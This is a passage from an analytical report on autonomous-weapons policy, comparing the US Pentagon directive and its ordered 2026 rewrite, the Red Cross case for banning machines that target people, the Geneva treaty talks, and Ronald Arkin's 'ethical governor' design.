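None of these checks depends on whether the target is a person. The type of target still matters, because a weapon that has already passed needs a fresh review if its "intended target sets" become substantially different from those officials approved. Without that review, a unit can't load a target profile for infantry into a weapon approved for use against tanks. Regional commanders likewise may not use an exempt weapon outside its exemption without specific approval. Commanders have less freedom than the name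 of this view suggests, because officials in Washington decide what kind of weapon they get and which targets they may use it against, and commanders use their own judgment within those limits.

A gun that guards an airfield shows how the clauses combine. If it fires by itself at incoming mortar rounds and attack drones while an operator watches, it is exempt from senior review. If it fires by itself at people who cross the fence, it needs the senior approvals, which it may get. If it detects the people but waits for an operator to choose whom to attack, it counts as semi-autonomous and is also exempt. A version on tracks, sent out alone to hunt for rocket launchers, would need senior approval even though it attacks only machines, because hunting doesn't count as defence.

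The weapon that hunts launchers is Canning's model case, yet it gets more scrutiny under the directive than the gun that identifies people as possible targets. Canning would probably have distrusted the gun, because he wanted an operator to control the robot whenever people were the target. How the directive classifies a weapon depends more on whether a person makes the final selection than on what the target is.

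### How strict the review is in practice

Outsiders can't tell how the senior review works in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through it, and that a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons at a briefing in January 2023. Later that year a spokesperson gave DefenseScoop (2023) much the same answer. The review may be so demanding that nobody applies, it may approve weapons quietly, or the services may design weapons to qualify for exemptions. Human Rights Watch also complained that it was unclear who decides whether a weapon needs the review. The 2023 text requires the services to document any exemption they claim and allows them to ask a working group of officials for advice.

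The review also comes fairly late, because formal development begins only after a preliminary design review, and "fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A laboratory could design a machine that selects people, and perhaps build a prototype, before the senior reviewers had to see it.

An October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, offers a little evidence. It surveyed ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon project that uses AI for tasks such as identifying targets or processing surveillance. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment. The Pentagon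 division that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The sample is tiny, some of the projects were at an early stage, and nothing shows that any of them was an autonomous weapon. Still, the senior review relies on this kind of monitoring and in-house expertise.

### Why context might matter more than the target

The best argument for the American approach is that the type of target is a poor guide to the danger. Canning's rule would have allowed LOCAAS, which hunted missile launchers, yet Pentagon officials did not field it because of the size and length of its search. Patriot crews have shot down friendly aircraft, although the system targets only machines. Conversely, a weapon that attacks people on an uninhabited islet where only enemy troops have landed might put no civilian at risk. Cherry and Johnson make a similar point about deserts and the high seas.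 American diplomats have argued at the UN talks in Geneva that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and setting.

On this view, the commander is best placed to decide how much human judgment is enough, because the commander knows the ground, the enemy and the civilians better than someone writing a general rule. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, wrote his 2021 principles for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in that spirit. As their title indicates, the principles concern the combat employment of armed autonomous systems, so they start from how people use them.

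Commanders also remain responsible. An artillery officer who shells a trench line does not approve each death, but he judges the area, the timing and the likely harm to civilians, and he answers for the result. Defenders of the directive think that activating an autonomous weapon can be the same sort of act. The comparison is fair up to a point, but an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, may select a target after activation that its commander never had in mind. This is why so much of the directive deals with testing and with breaking off engagements.

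Choosing the context helps least with surrender, because a commander can pick a place without civilians but can't ensure that no enemy soldier there will surrender or be wounded. On the islet, there might be no civilians for the weapon to mistake for soldiers, but it could still kill a soldier whom the law protects because he has surrendered or is wounded. Here the type of target matters in its own right, and a policy that treats it mainly as a reason to require paperwork doesn't seem to account for that.

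### "Appropriate" sets no floor

The directive sets no minimum level of human involvement that every weapon must meet, whatever its mission. Two sets of officials could reach opposite decisions about the same drone, such as one that hunts infantry in a ruined town, without either misreading the text. The directive also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but gives no figure for what is acceptable.

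Human Rights Watch concluded that the 2023 directive does nothing to curb the spread of autonomous weapons. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed the text with it, added that the directive could make them easier to develop. They have a point about the exemption for uncrewed vehicles, which removed a hurdle, but their claim is less convincing for weapons that select people, which need two rounds of approval that no treaty requires.

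Defenders can answer that the procedure sets a minimum, because tests, legal review and senior approval have to come before fielding, and the law of war applies afterwards. These requirements do constrain an army that respects its own procedures. But they govern who decides and in what order, and don't guarantee any particular amount of judgment about the person who is about to die. Keeping a commander responsible doesn't guarantee it either. He can be answerable for an attack he had no realistic way to foresee, in which case blaming him seems unfair, but excusing him leaves nobody to blame.

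British policy has a similar gap, although its wording is closer to the campaigners' phrase, "meaningful human control". An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, compares the official wording. The British Ministry of Defence's rules of November 2024 call for "appropriate human oversight", and a wider policy paper refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". "Control" sounds stricter than "judgment", but "context-appropriate" makes the requirement less strict again. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases distinguishes between people and equipment as targets.

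### The rewrite that the White House ordered in 2026

A policy that sets no minimum level of human judgment depends heavily on who writes it. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 3 gave the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the defence secretary, 90 days to issue an update of Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. The paragraph ordering the update doesn't mention people or materiel as targets.

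The 90 days ended on September 3. In late July, Tan (2026) still treated the update as pending and asked for tighter definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A search in early December found neither a revised text nor a news report of one. The department may have issued a revision, but the 2023 version is the latest available to quote on the treatment of people and materiel.

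It matters whether any new version keeps the word "materiel" in its list of exemptions, because without it, supervised weapons that select people could go through ordinary procurement without a senior official seeing them. The drafters could delete the word without a vote in Congress.

Critics of the rewrite have focused on its speed. In a letter about the order, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked whether 90 days was enough time to study the added risks. He also asked how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops, and warned that a foreign adversary might deliberately trigger accidents with hastily fielded systems.

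The order followed a dispute over who may set limits on these weapons. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon moved to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but thought today's AI too unreliable to run them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The same paper notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. Amodei objected to the AI's unreliability rather than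 to the type of target, so in principle a supporter of the directive could share his objection. They would disagree about whether the supplier or the department should judge if the AI is reliable enough.

Some members of Congress want to set limits of their own. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. This would close a gap, because software that lists people to attack, for an officer to approve, need not count as an autonomous weapon under the present definitions, however much the officer relies on it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise argues that software which fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right.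 A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. Both sets of provisions were still committee texts when they were reported, and neither could bind the Pentagon until the two chambers agreed on a bill and it became law.

### The new targeting doctrine and the planned command

The Pentagon had already approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, the publication that explains how US forces choose what to attack, in April 2026. The revision is unclassified, but the Pentagon hasn't released it. Bloomberg News reviewed a copy, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's account in June.

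By that account, a new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions (a person in the loop) to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (a person on the loop). It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Other passages warn against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and keep commanders responsible for following the law and the rules of engagement. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. Bloomberg doesn't mention any separate treatment of people and equipment as targets.

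A Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The reply concerns the present and the chapter concerns the future, so both can be true. Even for the present, the reply is true only if "AI" is read narrowly, because Phalanx already selects and shoots at targets by itself, and Directive 3000.09 exists to govern weapons that do so. The official also promised more than the directive requires, so the department could stop keeping that promise at any time without violating the directive.

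The Pentagon also wants many more of these machines. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer to build and supply robotic systems for all the services, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Project Agincourt, the team setting it up, plans to let regional commanders choose their own mix of systems instead of taking a standard set. The team's leaders wrote that "evidence will decide outcomes", meaning evidence from competitions, exercises and performance in combat, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

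The mission they describe concerns building and sustaining large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems. It doesn't cover engagement authority, and a new command would not by itself let a machine attack anyone. But the command would send far more weapons to a review designed for a few unusual ones, at a time when the department is trying to shorten approvals elsewhere. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a memo that aims to do this for counter-drone weapons. Officials with a long queue may find it easier to approve weapons, or to read the exemptions generously.

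The command doesn't exist yet. Under the schedule reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon is due to send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and the command is due to reach a first working capability by October 1, 2027. Congress must authorise a new combatant command. If it doesn't pass the legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

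## The view that autonomous weapons must never target people

The American directive allows officials to approve a weapon that selects people as targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect victims of war, wants a treaty that would ban such weapons. Its position closely resembles Canning's rule, but that rule was a design choice, while a treaty would legally bind every state that joined it.

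### The Red Cross position of 2021 and its restatement

From 2015 the ICRC urged states to agree on limits for autonomous weapons, but it left open whether these should be laws, policies or shared practices. On May 12, 2021, it came down in favour of law. The ICRC (2021) recommended:

- a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain
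- a ban on autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons"
- limits on all other autonomous weapons, covering the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, the presence of civilians, and supervision by people who can intervene in time

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, similarly wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

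Whoever activates an autonomous weapon does not choose or know the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), an updated version of an October 2025 paper, argues that the law therefore requires the user to judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. This is possible only if the number of possible outcomes is small, and the proposed limits on targets, area and time are meant to keep it small.

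The 2026 paper words the second ban slightly differently, to cover weapons that target humans "directly". The word "directly" matters because tanks have crews, and the paper lists tanks, fighter jets and warships among the objects that an autonomous weapon might still attack. The ICRC, like Canning, restricts what the machine may aim at and accepts that people inside the target may die.

The bans would not cover a robot that an operator drives and aims, since a person chooses its target, or a gun that picks out a person and then waits for approval to fire. In 2021 the ICRC knew of such sentry guns at some borders and bases, and noted that manufacturers had offered versions that fire by themselves. It knew of no autonomous weapon then in use against people, apart from anti-personnel landmines. The ICRC sees an advantage in banning a use of weapons before armies adopt it, and points to blinding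 lasers, which states banned in 1995 before anyone had fielded them.

The ban on unpredictable weapons could cover more weapons than it seems to. The 2026 paper names weapons that incorporate machine learning, and certain swarms, as likely examples. Testers may know quite accurately how often a trained image recogniser mistakes a bus for a tank without being able to explain any particular mistake. Such a weapon is predictable in one sense, but the ICRC also asks that its behaviour be explainable. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security anticipated this problem when he told Defense One (2021) that the debate might turn to what "unpredictable" means. He called the ICRC's approach nuanced because it drew on advocacy groups, some of which wanted a total ban, as well as on the US government, which had pushed for compliance with the existing laws of war.

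### Stricter than Canning about machines

The ICRC's treaty would change Canning's "Won't Target" for people to "Can't Target". It would also bar machines from engaging some of the targets that Canning's tables assign to them.

| Target | Canning's tables | The ICRC's proposed treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Missile flying at a warship, no civilians near | Machine may attack | Machine may attack, under supervision |
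| Rocket launcher on empty ground | Machine may attack | Machine may attack, within limits of time and area |
| The same launcher beside a block of flats | Machine may attack the launcher | Machine may not attack |
| Tank with its crew aboard, in an empty desert | Machine may attack | Machine may attack, within limits of time and area |
| Bridge that enemy troops are about to cross | Machine may attack | Machine may not attack |
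| Civilian truck that soldiers have taken over | Machine may attack | Machine may not attack |
| Soldier on foot | Only a person may attack | Only a person may attack |

The ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives "by nature", such as radars and warships, which excludes the bridge and the truck. A bridge or a truck is a military objective only through its use or intended use, which can change. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that searches for a kind of utility truck that enemy soldiers have taken over, when civilians fleeing the fighting may be driving the same kind. This limit also removes the mismatch between Canning's rule and his broader tables.

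The ICRC wants these weapons used only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, which excludes the launcher beside the flats. Taken literally, this condition would rule out a weapon if there were a single farmhouse in its search area. The ICRC would probably also consider Canning's robots unpredictable, and they might fail on that ground too. He wanted them to pass each other information about new types of weapon, so a robot could attack things that its commander hadn't known about that morning. The ICRC also wants a person to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off wherever that is feasible, which would require some of the operators Canning hoped to do without.

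In practice, the treaty would allow roughly what navies already do with Phalanx and Aegis, but little of what Canning envisioned on land.

### A profile that stands for a tank and one that stands for a person

The ICRC uses the idea of a target profile, which Richard Moyes examined in an August 2019 paper for Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. Moyes distinguishes weapons that apply force to a "where and when" from those that apply it to a "what". A gunner with an ordinary howitzer chooses a place and time because he believes the enemy is there. The user of an autonomous weapon supplies a description, called the target profile, and the weapon attacks whatever matches it.

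Landmines show how crude a target profile can be. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes under a weight of more than 10 kilograms, and an anti-vehicle mine under more than 150. The anti-personnel mine is meant for enemy soldiers, but a child or a goat can also set it off. The things that match a profile always differ somewhat from the things the designer means to hit, though the difference may be close to nothing for a weapon tuned to the sound of one particular enemy ship.

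Sensors can identify a tank more directly than an enemy fighter. A tank's shape and heat come from what it is, but no shape or temperature distinguishes fighters from other people. A weapon therefore has to use a stand-in, such as a uniform, a rifle, a pattern of movement, or age and sex. Moyes fears that armies would accept very poor stand-ins. He cites the suggestion that American assessments of drone strikes could count dead men of military age as combatants, and asks why officials who accept that after a strike would refuse it before one. He also notes that the law of armed conflict does not explicitly forbid identifying combatants by age, race or gender, although he thinks these markers alone would not satisfy it.

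Engineers might try to fix this by adding profiles of what the weapon must not attack, such as a vehicle with a red cross on it. Moyes objects that the law presumes people and objects to be civilian unless there is evidence otherwise. A weapon that spares only what it recognises as protected reverses that presumption, because civilians would have to make themselves recognisable to it. It might not recognise an ambulance with mud on its markings. Moyes is less concerned about a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft crosses its line of fire, since few things at sea need to be recognised.

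He considers a compromise that would allow target profiles of people only where users have effectively kept civilians out, but he thinks it is weak. It would prevent most cases of mistaken identity, but it would not protect soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also would not answer his moral objection that no one should be a target profile at all.

### The dignity argument

On this view, a weapon that selects people as targets kills them because they produce certain sensor readings, without anyone considering them as human beings. Moyes calls this a reduction of people to data points and thinks it wrongs soldiers as well as civilians. The objection would apply even to a weapon that never confused a civilian with a soldier. It also explains why the 2021 position mentions "ethical considerations" alongside the law, whereas the 2026 paper makes only the legal case.

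An obvious objection is that artillery made killing impersonal long before robots. Moyes argues that artillery differs because a gunner has decided that force should land at that place and time, while nobody looks at the readings that trigger an autonomous weapon. This is a real difference in who decides, but it is less clear whether a man in a trench gets more respect from a gunner who will never see him.

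Crewed vehicles are as difficult for this argument as they are for Canning's rule. Moyes says he objects to profiles of people, not to every system that ends up harming people, so the argument depends on a large moral difference between aiming at someone and merely expecting to kill him.

Concern for dignity also doesn't have to lead to a complete ban. In his Leiden doctoral thesis, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, Saxon (2016) argues that dignity is the reason international law exists, and that handing important value judgments to machines damages it. He concludes that people must decide whenever military necessity conflicts with humanity. But he sees no need for a person in more or less instinctive decisions, such as those in close-quarters combat, because a soldier who fires by reflex isn't deliberating. This exception is a problem because an enemy at close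 quarters may suddenly drop his rifle, and a soldier can sometimes stop himself from firing.

### The difficulty of judging a person's status

The legal argument does not depend on dignity. The ICRC's 2026 paper argues that whether the law protects a person depends on context, intention and events that may take only seconds. For example, a camera would record the same theft whether a civilian stole weapons from a military base to sell for his own profit or to help the enemy, but forces may attack him during the theft only in the second case.

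Surrender is no easier to recognise. A soldier who is laying down his rifle and one who is about to shoulder it may make similar movements. States also disagree on what a white flag means. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium take it as surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to talk. Wounded soldiers are hard to recognise too, because they may lie still, gesture wildly or crawl towards the enemy for help. The paper adds that sending out a swarm that cannot recognise surrendering or wounded soldiers might amount to denial of quarter, the crime of fighting so that there are no survivors.

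Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that human soldiers also get these judgments wrong, and Arkin thinks machines could eventually do better. The ICRC says that, because a machine doesn't apply the law, the proper comparison is between people who use weapons on targets they have chosen and people who use weapons that find their own targets, rather than between soldiers and machines. It thinks the second group will always have a harder time foreseeing the effects. This fairly describes who is responsible, but it doesn't show that more protected people would die, because a commander who can't foresee each strike might still hit fewer of them on average. If machines did achieve that, the status argument would support a demanding performance test rather than a ban, so the case for a permanent ban rests much more on dignity.

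### Misuse by armed groups and criminals

The third argument concerns groups that would ignore legal limits on using these weapons. Ahead of the Geneva conference in November 2026, the UN human rights office warned that autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminal organisations unless states prohibit them, according to A News, a Turkish news outlet. The military advantages that the ICRC lists include that such weapons could keep attacking when radio links are jammed and that a few people could launch many of them. A gang would value these advantages as much as an army does.

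A gang won't obey a treaty, so a treaty would have to work indirectly, by stopping states and companies from developing weapons that others could buy, steal or copy. That could plausibly work for complicated weapons that only an industry can make, but it is less likely to work for an ordinary drone with some added software. The ICRC itself observed in 2021 that many remote-controlled systems could already find and track targets by themselves, and that a software upgrade or a change of doctrine would let them fire on their own too. If converting a weapon is that easy, allowing machines that attack only machines also carries some risk, because a robot that hunts rocket launchers already has the gun, sensors and mobility it would need to hunt people.

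### Sharkey's wider ban

The British roboticist Noel Sharkey goes further than the ICRC and holds that robots should not be armed at all. In September 2009 he and three colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. In its mission statement, the committee asked governments to discuss a ban on developing, deploying or using armed autonomous unmanned systems, and said that machines should not be allowed to decide to kill people. The proposed ban is a little narrower than Sharkey's view because it would still allow armed drones that an operator controls remotely. But it makes no exception for autonomous robots that attack only other machines, so it would rule out Canning's entire scheme.

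The ease of conversion is a good reason to draw the line there, because inspectors can see whether a robot carries a gun but not what its software will recognise next month. But a ban this wide also forbids machines that endanger hardly anyone. It would outlaw an uncrewed boat that shoots down missiles heading for a hospital ship, even though the boat never aims at a person and the sea around it may be empty. The ICRC's proposal would avoid this by regulating such weapons instead of banning them, but it depends on trusting states to limit software that outsiders can't easily check.

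### What the landmine treaty shows

Supporters of a ban on targeting people often cite landmines. The ICRC regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, because the victim sets them off. States first restricted them in 1980, in a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 1996 they added stricter rules on fencing, monitoring and how long mines may stay active. Most states still thought these rules too weak for mines that people trigger. In 1997 they agreed on a treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, but no treaty bans anti-vehicle mines.

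The precedent shows that states can write the distinction between people and machines into law, based on what triggers the weapon. They have also had to defend that distinction, because diplomats worried that a person could set off anti-vehicle mines with sensitive fuses or with devices that explode when someone tampers with them. Other treaties draw similar distinctions. Armies kept lasers for use against equipment after the ban on using them to blind people. The 2008 convention on cluster munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each is designed to find and engage a single "target object" and meets some further conditions. The CBU-105 does not qualify because it has 40 submunitions.

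The analogy with anti-personnel mines fails because the reason for banning them need not apply to autonomous weapons. States banned the mines because they maim civilians indiscriminately, often years after a war, not because being killed by a device violates human dignity. A drone can shut itself down after an hour and carry better sensors than a mine. Someone who thinks machines will learn to tell soldiers from civilians can therefore consistently support the mine treaty and oppose a treaty against autonomous weapons that target people.

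The legality of anti-vehicle mines also doesn't show that letting machines attack machines is safe. A loaded bus can set off a mine that takes 150 kilograms of pressure to detonate. States left those mines legal, but even the ICRC follows that precedent only partly, since it wants much tighter limits on autonomous weapons that attack vehicles.

Limited membership also weakens the mine ban treaty. The ICRC credits the treaty with greatly reducing the number of mine victims, but admits that military powers are reluctant to give up mines before their rivals do. The United States, Russia and Israel never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice of withdrawal because they feared Russia. States can evidently abandon a weapons ban they once accepted if they feel threatened enough.

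### The Geneva talks in the autumn of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

A News reports that in September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument without settling whether it would be legally binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article by a treaty supporter, calls the group's report "heavily watered-down". Neither account mentions a separate rule for weapons that target people. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots were still calling for such a rule in November, which suggests but doesn't prove that the experts had not agreed on one.

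In October, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The resolution can't oblige anyone to negotiate, and backing it didn't commit states to any particular rule. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has asked specifically for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, whether by design or in practice.

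The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on November 16. Russia held up the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, as reported in Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press. Løvold reports that a clear majority at first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and that the text then shrank:

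- By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon, the draft spoke of a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law.
- At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, it proposed to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
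- By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The states adopted the last version early on November 21. Under it, the experts are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028 and recommend its legal form. The states could not agree on the word "negotiate", although some newspapers reported that they had agreed to open formal negotiations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument remained possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate one. The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thoni, expects the talks to clarify which weapons the law can prohibit and which it can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international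 'killer robots' pact*. That leaves room for a ban on targeting people but doesn't commit any state to one.

### The objections of the United States, Russia and Israel

The United States objects to new binding law and has long maintained that states should comply with the law of war they already have. According to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of The Guardian's reporting, the Americans at the conference pointed out that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that same week, but they hesitated to accept a binding treaty. This position fits the Pentagon's directive, which the Pentagon would have to tighten under the ICRC's treaty.

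Russia would not accept the words "negotiate" or "prohibitions and restrictions" in the text, and its head of delegation reportedly insisted that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Diplomats quoted by Antena 3 accused the Russians of deliberate obstruction and said the Americans had looked for a compromise, but Løvold blames both countries.

Israel also stated its opposition to a binding instrument, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), which lists Israel, Russia and the United States as the main states blocking the talks. The conference coverage includes no separate Israeli argument about weapons that target people.

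As reported, these objections don't depend on whether a weapon targets people or machines, so they would apply equally to a binding treaty on attacking tanks. More than three governments hold them. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding agreement, though the same article describes European and NATO states as supporting a new protocol or being open to one. If the experts recommend a binding protocol in 2028, any party to the convention can still refuse it. States that want a ban sooner could negotiate one elsewhere, for example through the General Assembly, as Stop Killer Robots has suggested. States negotiated the 1997 mine ban outside the convention, but the largest military powers didn't sign it.

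## The view that machines may target people if they identify them well enough

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, would let a robot attack people on its own if it followed the law of war at least as well as soldiers do. Unlike Canning and the ICRC, he sets a standard of performance and thinks machines could eventually meet it. He proposed software for such a robot to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and then began designing it. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported that the office gave him $300,000 over three years and that the Pentagon might never use the result.

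### Why a robot might hold its fire

A soldier who waits until he is certain that an approaching driver is hostile may die, so he has a reason to shoot while he is still unsure. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, 2010) argues that a robot doesn't have to protect itself and its commander can accept losing it, so it can hold its fire until it has better evidence. But Arkin wants robots to work alongside soldiers, and this advantage shrinks when soldiers are next to the robot, because waiting puts them at risk.

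Arkin also thinks that robots would behave better because they feel no fear or anger. He cites a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office of soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq. About 10 per cent reported mistreating noncombatants, and angry soldiers were nearly twice as likely to do so. Seventeen per cent thought that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. The answers are disturbing, but they don't measure unlawful killing. The 10 per cent includes people who kicked someone or damaged property unnecessarily, and Arkin has no comparable figure for a robot.

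Stress can also distort what people see. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack them. Schmitt and Thurnher, law professors at the US Naval War College, write in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. A machine might not have made that mistake, but hostility is much harder to measure than altitude.

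Robots would remove only some of the causes of war crimes that Arkin lists. A robot would not seek revenge for a dead friend, but programmers would still have to turn unclear orders into software, and a commander who wanted a high body count could send robots to produce it. James Beldon, a Royal Air Force officer, supports Arkin in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015) but concedes that the case rests mainly on human failings, since nobody has yet proved that machines would do better. In 2022 he added that people had committed Russia's war crimes in Ukraine, and he blamed those throughout the Russian chain of command. This weakens his argument, because the same commanders would also decide what their robots may attack.

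### How the governor decides

The main part of Arkin's design is the ethical governor, which Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. It works as follows:

1. Before the mission, people write two kinds of constraint. Forbidding constraints come from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and one might protect hospitals. Obligating constraints come from the rules of engagement and specify what the robot must attack, such as enemy convoys.
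2. During the mission, the robot's sensors detect a possible target and estimate how certain the identification is. The estimate has to reach a threshold that people set in advance.
3. When the robot proposes an attack, the governor turns sensor readings, maps and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone".
4. The governor compares these statements with every forbidding constraint. A single violation blocks the attack.
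5. If nothing forbids the attack, the governor looks for a constraint that obliges it. If there is none, the robot does not fire.
6. The governor then compares weapons and release points to find an effective attack that does little collateral damage. It blocks the attack if every option would do too much damage for a target of that importance.

Steps 4 and 5 make up the firing condition. Let *F* be the set of forbidding constraints and *O* the set of obligating constraints, and let *c*(*a*, *s*) be true when constraint *c* applies to attack *a* in situation *s*. Then:

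$$\text{permit}(a,s) \iff \big(\forall c \in F:\ \neg c(a,s)\big) \land \big(\exists c \in O:\ c(a,s)\big)$$

The attack must not violate any constraint that forbids action, and at least one constraint must require it. It must also meet the identification threshold and the condition on estimated damage.

This is stricter than the law, which allows soldiers to attack enemy fighters but does not oblige them to. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, add the obligation partly so that investigators can trace every lethal shot to an instruction that one person wrote and another accepted. A robot with no obligating constraints would never fire. The commander decides which classes of target the robot must attack, and the robot determines whether a particular person belongs to one of them.

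### A funeral in a cemetery

In 2006 the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban fighters at a funeral. Arkin's team recreated the event in MissionLab, a program for planning and simulating robot missions. In the simulation, a drone armed with missiles and bombs flies a set route and may attack groups of enemy soldiers inside two kill zones. It detects fighters in a cemetery inside one of the zones and proposes an attack, because the team had set it to propose one for every enemy it identified.

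The governor now has four statements, which are that the target is in the kill zone, that the drone has identified it, that it is a gathering of enemy soldiers, and that it is close to a cultural landmark. One constraint forbids attacking an identified target near a cultural landmark. The governor therefore blocks the attack, even though the mission obliges the drone to attack such groups, and the drone continues on its route. If the same fighters had gathered in an empty field inside the zone, no constraint would have forbidden the attack, and the governor would then have estimated the damage.

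The written description of this constraint prohibits attacks on cultural property, but the coded version prohibits attacks on anything near it. Coding the rule made it more cautious, though a programmer could as easily make a rule too loose. The governor blocked the attack because of the cemetery, and its decision relied on the existing identification of the fighters at the funeral.

In another simulation, the drone found an enemy convoy between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor chose a release point that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi. The governor used a table with five levels of military necessity, which allows no collateral damage at the lowest level and even "high" damage at the highest. The team described these values as hypothetical.

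Schmitt and Thurnher explain why such a table is hard to get right. Destroying a command post in an attack that kills five civilians brings a greater military advantage early in a war than when the enemy is already in disarray. They think a machine could estimate the civilian harm, because armies already do that with data and formulas, but they expect judging the military advantage to be challenging for machines.

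### The responsibility advisor

The philosopher Robert Sparrow has objected that nobody could fairly be blamed if an autonomous robot committed a war crime. Arkin's answer is the responsibility advisor, software that makes people accept responsibility before the mission starts. An operator enters a name, a military number and the date of his latest training, and chooses a mission that a superior has approved. The advisor shows the operator's obligations in plain language with related cases from the news, and he ticks a box for each obligation. It then shows any prohibitions that have changed since his training. Finally, he types his name to accept responsibility for the mission.

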